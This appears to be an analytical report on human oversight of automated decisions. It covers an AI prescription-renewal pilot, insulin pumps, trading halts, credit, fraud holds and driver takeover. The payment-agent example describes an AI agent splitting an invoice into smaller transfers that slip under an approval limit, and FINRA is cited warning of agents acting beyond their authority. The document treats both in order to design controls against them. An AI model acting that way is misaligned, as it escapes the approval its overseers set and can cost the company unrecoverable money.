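That way of counting can only raise the score, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had doubts about, and could clear them. Nobody rechecked the 66 that the first physician had approved, though another physician might have found a problem. The 97 percent figure is therefore too generous, but 91 percent may be too harsh, since physicians disagree with one another. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98 percent, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may define agreement differently.

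The nine overly cautious decisions are unneeded escalations, and they outnumber the six doubtful renewals. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, has also called the program overly cautious, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune it to approve more. Whether it should depends on how many wrong renewals the extra approvals would include. At the costs used earlier, $1,000 for a wrong renewal and $40 for a review, preventing one wrong renewal saves as much as 25 unneeded reviews cost.

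The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but this is hard to reconcile with the details of Doctronic's program. The share of requests that the program approves is one of the company's own benchmarks, and a patient whose request it does not approve can have a free video visit, which uses a physician's time. Doctronic normally charges $39 for a visit and $4 for a renewal.

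Later data are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the figures on October 22, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, at most about a quarter. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in those 13 both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

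A completion rate of a quarter seems to conflict with the 72 percent that the program recommended for renewal in the first five months, but the two figures may have different denominators. If many people gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, the later count would include them and the earlier one might not. There were also so few completed renewals that, if only these count toward 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached that total by the end of September.

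If the program had worked alone, the 13 flagged renewals would have become missed escalations. If they came from the completed renewals, the rate was above 2 percent, close to the 3 percent that neither physician approved in the earlier data. The figures do not show how serious the 13 were. In the first few months, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The state has asked 10 volunteer clinicians to check the company's results.

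### Data the program does not see

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which is a deeper limitation of using their agreement with the program as a measure. If that information left out a patient's failing kidney, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and it would count as a success in the statistics.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials showing that the program has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The approved list includes drugs that need blood tests for safe use, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

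The state had considered the problem in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a health record may contain but a dispensing record may lack: blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, drug reactions and hospital discharge notes. If a specialist stopped a drug last week, the old prescription may still look active in the dispensing data. The office acknowledges that this history matters most in long-term illness, the only kind the program covers.

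The office weighed three options: require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free telehealth visit before any renewal, have it recommend one or the other and record the reason if the patient refused, or change nothing. It chose the second, mainly to protect access. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring a record or visit might exclude the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions. The office also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from their own records without asking the prescriber.

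The weakest part of the memorandum is its claim that the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, the office proposes blood tests for several drugs that are still on the list:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first fill to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review every six months |
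| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Require a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These proposals partly address the concern raised by Jaiswal and colleagues. A program cannot detect low potassium without a test result, but it can escalate because the result is missing. This would lead to more referrals, especially for patients whose records are scattered or who have no regular doctor, which seems reasonable for a blood thinner. The office's list of contract changes so far includes the new counting rule and the removal of the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. It does not include the new screening questions or tests, though Doctronic could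 adopt them without amending the contract.

It is also not entirely clear who is responsible for an error. The state says that putting a licensed physician's name on every renewal makes a practitioner accountable. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

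### When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to take it. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the pump's *basal rate*, the steady background flow of insulin. With most systems, the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal.

An insulin pump cannot safely stop and wait for its user. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a person whose supply stops can become dangerously ill within hours. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness even sooner. The fallback therefore has to be a dose that is reasonably safe without a recent glucose reading.

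Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016 as the first system of this kind, leaves automatic mode when sensor readings are lost or doubtful, or when glucose stays very high, for example above 300 milligrams per deciliter for an hour. It also does so after delivering insulin at its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum rate for two and a half.

The limits on time at maximum or minimum insulin delivery are useful because they are based on the program's actions as well as the sensor readings. If hours of maximum insulin have not brought glucose down, the tube may be blocked or the sensor may be wrong. A person needs to check in either case, so the program does not have to distinguish between them. The user can often keep the 670G in automatic mode by pricking a finger and entering the glucose reading.

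Later systems use gentler fallbacks:

| System | What happens without sensor readings |
|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | A cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then manual mode, with rates that the user and clinician set in advance |
| Tandem Control-IQ | After 20 minutes, the preset rates, with a cap. Automatic dosing resumes when readings return |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, the lower of the preset rate and the program's own recent rate, until readings return |

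The frequency of handovers has changed a great deal. Berget and colleagues (2020) found that 92 children and young adults using the 670G pump spent about 66 percent of their time in automatic mode in the first month and 51 percent in the sixth, which left the pump in manual mode for nearly 12 hours a day. At another clinic, Lal and colleagues (2019) found that about a third of users had stopped using automatic mode within a year, most often because of trouble with the sensor. Each of the pump's requests had a sound medical reason, but together they required more work than many people were willing to do.

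Medtronic's next system, the 780G, allows longer periods at its delivery limits and requires fewer finger pricks. Its first 4,120 European users spent an average of about 94 percent of the time in automatic mode, leaving roughly an hour and a half a day outside it. People who choose a new device and share their data may be more committed than most, which would overstate the improvement over the 670G. Still, much of the gain probably came from better sensors and fewer interruptions, rather than from users getting better at responding to the system's requests.

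### Time, missing data and the right to ask for a person

When a person has less time to take over, the fallback has to do more on its own. An insulin pump must keep dosing safely through the night, while a mammogram can wait a few days for a second reader with little harm. A prescription renewal falls between the two, and the date the patient should run out can often be predicted from the date of the last fill and the number of days it covers. A renewal program could use that date to set a deadline for the physician, but Doctronic's agreement does not.

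The pump can also detect missing data more easily, because it should receive a glucose reading every few minutes. A prescription program can detect missing data only if someone writes a rule for it, for instance that a patient on chlorthalidone must have a recent blood panel. ChestLink has the whole image but lacks the patient's symptoms, which may make a faint shadow important. In all three cases, a wrong value is harder to catch than a missing one.

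A patient's right to ask for a person covers some of what the software misses. Patients in Utah can use it at any time without giving a reason, and someone who feels dizzy on a new dose may know something that no database records. But nobody can feel a slow fall in potassium, so the right cannot replace a required blood test. It also helps only people who know that software is making the decision. A Utah patient sees the option on the screen, whereas someone whose chest X-ray the software has cleared may never learn that no radiologist looked at it. Insulin pump users can take control whenever they like, but they must then work out their own doses, so their clinics have to teach them how before they need to take over.

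## Finance: halting trades and referring decisions about customers

A faulty trading system can lose money faster than anyone can work out what is wrong. Trading systems therefore usually stop first and involve a person afterwards, mainly to decide when and how to start again. Decisions about individual customers allow more time. A loan application can wait a day, so a bank can send it to an employee without stopping anything else.

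Halting a trading program is usually low-risk because a firm that doesn't send an order loses no more than an opportunity. Halting is riskier halfway through a pair of trades. If the program has bought shares but not yet sold something else to offset the risk, stopping leaves the firm exposed.

### Knight Capital, minute by minute

The fault at Knight Capital began before August 1, 2012. On July 27, the firm began installing new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, but a technician missed one. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and never retested Power Peg.

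The SEC order gives only a few clock times, but they are enough to reconstruct the morning:

- *8:01 a.m.* An internal system starts sending emails that name the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. Knight did not design these emails as alerts, and staff generally do not read them.
- *9:30 a.m.* The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders for customers and does not stop when it has filled them. Senior staff see large positions building up.
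- *9:30 to about 10:15 a.m.* Technology staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers that are working correctly, and those servers start running Power Peg too.
- *About 10:15 a.m.* Knight stops the orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they passed their account's $2 million limit within the first second, so nobody could have reacted in time even if the screen had shown the limit.

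The missing trigger was the automatic cap on Knight's total exposure mentioned earlier. One of the firm's trading groups already used a similar control, with strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. A second trigger could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would have caught the fault sooner, but a cap on total exposure works whatever the cause.

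Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for different reasons.

### Layers of control

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted it in 2010 to require brokers to block orders that look erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule sets no dollar figure, so each firm chooses its own limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

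The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, are more specific about what happens after a control is triggered. The table combines them with US exchange controls.

| Control | When it fires | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order checks (EU) | An order breaks a limit on price, value or volume | That order | The risk team verifies the order and a designated person authorizes it |
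| Repeat limit (EU) | A strategy has run a preset number of times | The trading system | A designated staff member turns it back on |
| Kill function (EU) | The firm decides there is an emergency | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders | The firm follows its own continuity plan |
| Price band (US) | A stock's best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | That stock, for five minutes | The exchange that lists it holds an auction |
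| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous close | All US stock trading | Trading reopens after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20 percent fall |

The EU entries follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and each permission covers one specific trade. People can therefore release an order that was blocked unnecessarily without loosening the limit for the next one.

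The kill function cancels unfilled orders but cannot undo completed trades. At Knight, it would have stopped the losses from growing, but the firm would still have had to deal with the positions it already had. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for managing such positions and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. A firm's own system may be too broken to cancel orders, so trading venues need a kill function too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue uses it when a member asks because it cannot delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

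RTS 6 also requires both the responsible trader and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average rate of about $12 million every five seconds. Alerts can help people diagnose a fault, but only an automatic block would have been fast enough to contain Knight's.

Price bands protect the market from errors that get past a firm's own controls. While Knight's router was running, 37 of the stocks it traded moved by more than 10 percent. US exchanges introduced the present bands the following year. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band extends either side of a recent average price, by 5 percent for large stocks priced above $3 and by 10 percent for most others above $3. A large stock with a recent average price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The 15-second wait before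 a trading pause filters out brief disturbances, and the exchange can extend the five-minute pause by another five minutes, according to the LULD Plan website.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, published the clearest recent guidance on these controls in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which is not binding, distinguishes a *hard block*, which a trader cannot override, from a *soft block*, which warns the trader but lets the order proceed if the trader insists. A limit that the trading desk can lift on its own is a soft block, even if the firm calls it a hard block. Traders also must not get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

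ESMA also asks firms to account for AI when they set their limits, because some firms now use machine learning to generate signals that ordinary trading software acts on automatically. It warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Such software is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so these trading rules are the main regulation that applies to it.

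### China's halts of January 2016

A halt can make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it starts. The best-known example is China in January 2016. After a crash in 2015, the authorities had introduced market-wide halts based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. The table compares these halts with those in two other countries.

| | First halt | Second halt | Closed for the day |
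|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| United States | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% |
| India | 10%, up to 45 minutes | 15%, up to 1 hour 45 minutes | 20% |

The halts took effect at the start of the year. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent soon after 1 p.m., and trading paused for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On January 7, the index fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7 percent only a couple of minutes after the pause, so the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened. That evening the securities regulator suspended the mechanism, which had operated for four trading days.

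The regulator blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear being locked in sell early and push the price toward the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a model of a market with a trading halt. As the price nears the threshold, it falls lower and swings more than it would without the halt, which makes reaching the threshold more likely.

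The evidence from real markets is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of the same pattern near the lower limit, where panic selling should appear. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a stock that reached its limit went into a short auction. In March 2020, the US market fell 7 percent on four days and trading halted each time, but the fall never reached 13 percent. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that those halts had calmed the market without apparent harm.

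China's case is inconclusive because investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the design of China's trading halts made a rush to sell more rational than it would be in New York or Mumbai. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop everyone from selling until the next day. In the US, the gap between the first halt and a full-day closure is 13 points.

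India's halts also depend on the time of day. After a 10 percent move, trading stops for 45 minutes if the move comes before 1 p.m., for 15 minutes if it comes between 1 p.m. and 2:30 p.m., and not at all if it comes later. An auction then reopens the market, according to DSIJ's *NSE Circuit Breakers on Union Budget 2026*. Singapore avoids abrupt halts in individual stocks by letting trading continue within a new price band after a five-minute cooling-off period, under the rules of the exchange operator SGX.

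### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system prepared to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

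The trader checked the size of the order, but the field showed the wrong value. A data feed had failed, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected figure to look right. The software should have stopped the order, because it could not calculate the order's value without the price.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The one warning about the whole basket was at the bottom. It should have shown that the order exceeded a $100 million soft limit, but it showed no total because of the missing price. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click,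 as the system allowed. A final window gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
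| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which probably reduced the total sold as much as any limit did. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

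The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. The London system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, which was 34 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. The firm afterwards cut that limit to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for the basket. These limits would stop another $444 billion order, but an order for ten times the intended amount, $580 million, would probably still produce only warnings that a trader could dismiss.

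Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends in *Market Access Rule* making sure that limits return to their previous values after temporary changes. An expiry date on each change would do this automatically.

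The people watching the market did not intervene in time. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the first desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the error and cancelled the orders.

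Most of Citigroup's warnings went to the trader who had just made the mistake and believed the order was correct. ESMA's briefing recommends that a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to override a soft block, and that repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. Retyping the value would have given this trader a chance to notice that it was in the wrong box. One warning with the correct total would also have been easier to take in than 711 lines, for the reasons given earlier under alarm fatigue.

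People can still make mistakes after a block has worked, as a smaller loss at the same firm shows. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring screen did not link the two orders, and staff saw only the rejected purchase. Unaware that the matching sale was missing, they split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares. This pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

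### Refusing credit

Speed matters less in refusing a loan than in halting trades, and the harm falls mainly on one customer. European law therefore gives that customer rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives an online refusal of credit as an example.

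A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, the firm must involve a person when the customer asks, though the request usually comes after the decision.

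Firms can avoid Article 22 if a person really makes the decision. European data protection authorities have advised that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result, so routinely confirming the software's output is not enough.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

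The judgment leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case noted that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A bank can assess its own position by counting how often staff depart from the score and checking whether they have good reasons. If staff refuse 99 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, the bank will struggle to show that staff, rather than the score, are making the decisions.

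In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that the company must explain in plain terms how it used her data to reach the result, and that a copy of the formula is not enough. This makes the right to contest a decision more useful, because a customer who knows that an old debt lowered her score can show that she has paid it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's own version of Article 22 to allow more fully automated decisions, but customers can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

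### Holding a suspicious payment

Fraud checks combine a halt, as in trading, with a decision about a customer, as in lending. The bank can stop a payment at once, but then someone has to contact the customer, who may know something the software does not. Since October 2024, UK rules have allowed a bank to delay a payment for up to four business days while it investigates, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a third party is defrauding the customer. By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs, unless doing so would be unlawful.

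These rules give a hold a purpose and a deadline, which many escalation designs lack. A hold can still do harm, for example if it delays the payment for a house. Fast payment systems may leave no time for a hold. In the euro area, an instant payment has to arrive within 10 seconds, which is too short for human review, so a bank that suspects fraud will generally have to reject the payment and let the customer try again after a check.

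### What regulators expect of AI agents

An AI agent that can make payments acts as fast as trading software, and its decisions affect individual people. Financial regulators have begun to address such agents, mostly in general terms.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns brokers that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where people should oversee agents, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict what they can do. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that also cover agents. Under the proposal, firms would match their controls, including human oversight, to the harm each system could do. The FCA has said it plans no special rules for AI and will rely on existing duties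 to customers. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, may change retail finance.

None of these documents sets an amount above which a person must approve a payment, or a deadline for that person's answer. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes thresholds based on risk and amount but leaves the values to future work. The older trading rules give designers more usable detail, specifying who may release a blocked order and how to count orders that belong together.

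### Payment limits for an agent: a worked example

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent may pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay a fraudster. The company can set its limit at the amount where a human check pays for itself:

limit = cost of a check / (probability that the payment is wrong × share of the money the company would lose)

Assume that having a person check a payment costs $5 in staff time and catches every mistake. About 1 percent of payments to familiar suppliers are wrong, compared with 10 percent when the supplier is new or has changed its bank details. On average, the company can recover three quarters of a mistaken card payment but none of a mistaken bank transfer.

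| Payment method | Familiar supplier, same bank details | New supplier or changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Card | $5 / (0.01 × 0.25) = $2,000 | $5 / (0.10 × 0.25) = $200 |
| Bank transfer | $5 / (0.01 × 1) = $500 | $5 / (0.10 × 1) = $50 |

The company replaces the $50 limit with a hard stop, so a person approves every transfer to a new account. Otherwise, a fraudster who learned of the limit could send any number of invoices for $49.

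Now a familiar supplier sends an invoice for $1,800 and accepts only bank transfers. The limit is $500, so a person should approve the payment. Instead, the agent divides it into four transfers of $450. It need not intend to evade the limit, since it may simply have found that smaller payments succeed. What gets through depends on what the control adds up:

| What the control checks | Amount paid without approval |
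|---|---|
| Each transfer separately | $1,800 |
| The new transfer plus completed transfers to that supplier this week | Up to $1,800, if the agent sends all four before the first is complete |
| The new transfer plus completed and pending transfers to that supplier this week | $450 |
| The full invoice, before the first transfer | $0 |

Trading rules already deal with each of these problems. ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to both the original order and the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into, and to check the running total. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits left out outstanding orders, which is the weakness in the second row.

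Checking the full invoice fails if the agent records the purchase as four separate invoices, so the company also needs to check the weekly total for each supplier. A third limit, perhaps $5,000 a day across all suppliers, covers errors that spread across many accounts. When the agent reaches that limit, the company should suspend its authority to make payments.

The bank or payment service should enforce these limits so that the agent cannot change them. When an invoice triggers a limit, the agent holds it and carries on with the others. It sends the named approver the full amount, the bank details and any payments already made toward the same invoice. If the approver has not answered two days before the invoice is due, the request goes to a second person. If that person does not answer either, the invoice stays unpaid, since a late fee will usually cost less than a transfer the company cannot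 recover. An insurance premium needs an earlier deadline, because a late payment could end the cover. Approval releases only that invoice and does not change the limit.

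## Robots and vehicles: taking over in real time

A company can leave a doubtful invoice unpaid until someone answers. A car at freeway speed keeps moving while its driver works out what is going on. The earlier rule that a person must be able to take over before harm occurs therefore becomes a demand on the machine:

time the machine can stay safe alone > takeover time

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second, about 67 miles an hour, and warns its driver ten seconds before it would reach a stopped truck. The truck is 300 meters away, and the car needs some of that distance to stop. Braking hard, at 6 meters per second squared, takes v²/2a, or 75 meters. That leaves 225 meters, so the driver has 7.5 seconds to start braking. On a wet road that allows only half that deceleration, the driver has 5 seconds.

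The car can give the driver more time by slowing gently as soon as it issues the warning. If it slows by 1 meter per second every second, the driver on the dry road has about 11 seconds instead of 7.5. This is often easier than getting people to take over faster.

The inequality has to hold for slow drivers as well as typical ones. If 999 drivers in 1,000 brake within 7.5 seconds, a fleet that issues 10,000 such warnings a day will still have about ten failures a day.

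### Touching the controls and understanding the road

The largest collection of take-over times is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Drivers had their hands and feet off the controls and then had to take over. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the event that called for action, to the first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

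Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes that time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Extra distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | 40 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and idle | +1.19 s | 36 m |
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 s | 41 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −30 m |
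| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers who are given more time to take over tend to use it, as the third row shows, and this explains the longest times. A slow takeover is not always a bad one. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, perhaps because they checked their mirrors and adjusted their seats first.

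The average of 2.72 seconds excludes drivers who never reacted, so being well under the 7.5-second limit is limited reassurance. Many participants had also practiced earlier in the same session. Only five of the studies used a real car, and some people may have reacted more slowly in a simulator because they were in no danger. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

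They also measured when drivers acted but not whether they acted correctly. Some of the fastest responses were violent braking or steering. *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 study of takeover readiness, separates the physical act of taking over from regaining awareness of the situation and interpreting the request. A simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), found that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner. But once the researchers accounted for drivers' spare mental capacity, awareness did little to improve predictions of takeover time, so a quick takeover is poor evidence that the driver understands what is happening on the road.

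Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Merat and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to steer steadily again after automation handed back control. Set beside the average from Zhang and colleagues, the results look like this:

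| What the driver has achieved | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, steering or button press | 2.7 s | 82 m |
| About as good a picture of where other cars are as more watching will give | 7–12 s | 210–360 m |
| A good idea of their relative speeds | 20 s or more | 600 m or more |
| Steady steering | 35–40 s | 1,050–1,200 m |

These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show how any one driver would respond over time. They suggest that within ten seconds of a warning, most drivers will have a foot on the brake and a rough idea of where the other cars are, which may be enough to slow down in lane. Moving into a gap in the next lane also requires knowing how fast the car behind is approaching, and ten seconds is probably too short to judge that.

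### What UN rules require when the driver does not answer

UN Regulation 157 sets out a procedure for handing control back to the driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. The original version applied at speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 and added provisions for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amendment took effect in January 2023.

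A handover under the regulation works as follows:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. It also switches off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe) explains in its introduction to the rules.
2. If the driver does not respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds and include something the driver can feel.
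3. If the driver takes the wheel, the system checks for signs of attention, such as looking at the road, before it gives up control.
4. If nobody takes over, the car starts a *minimal-risk maneuver*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually at no more than 4 meters per second squared. After a severe fault it may start at once.

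The third step deals with a driver who grabs the wheel without looking up, though a camera can confirm only where the driver is looking.

At 30 meters per second, the car covers 300 meters during the ten seconds and another 112.5 while stopping. The full sequence takes 17.5 seconds and more than 400 meters. When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough to complete the sequence before the event. A map can provide that much notice. A car that first detects an obstacle 200 meters ahead has less than 7 seconds before reaching it, so it must brake without counting on the driver's help.

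None of this works in a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires a company-wide system for managing safety and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel set of technical rules requires the manufacturer to show that the system can perform the entire driving task. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles once they are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

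The older regulation gives inspectors numbers to check, such as a ten-second wait for the driver to take over. The new approach depends more on how good the manufacturer's argument is and whether assessors can find what it leaves out. This is harder to enforce, but a fixed wait would be of little use in a car that has no driver.

### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Driverless fleets still use people to answer the cars' questions remotely. Waymo described its arrangement in a February 2026 letter that the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) published. About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Each question goes to the next available assistant with the right training, and no assistant watches a particular car. An answer takes seconds on average, but the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives,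 and it can reject any answer it receives.

A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's US centers, and about 250 for its centers in the Philippines. At 30 meters per second, a car moves 15 meters during a round trip to the Philippines, not counting the time a person takes to respond. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance to the car and uses people for less urgent questions, such as how to get around an obstacle. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over. No US rule limits this delay, and companies appear to set their own limits, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

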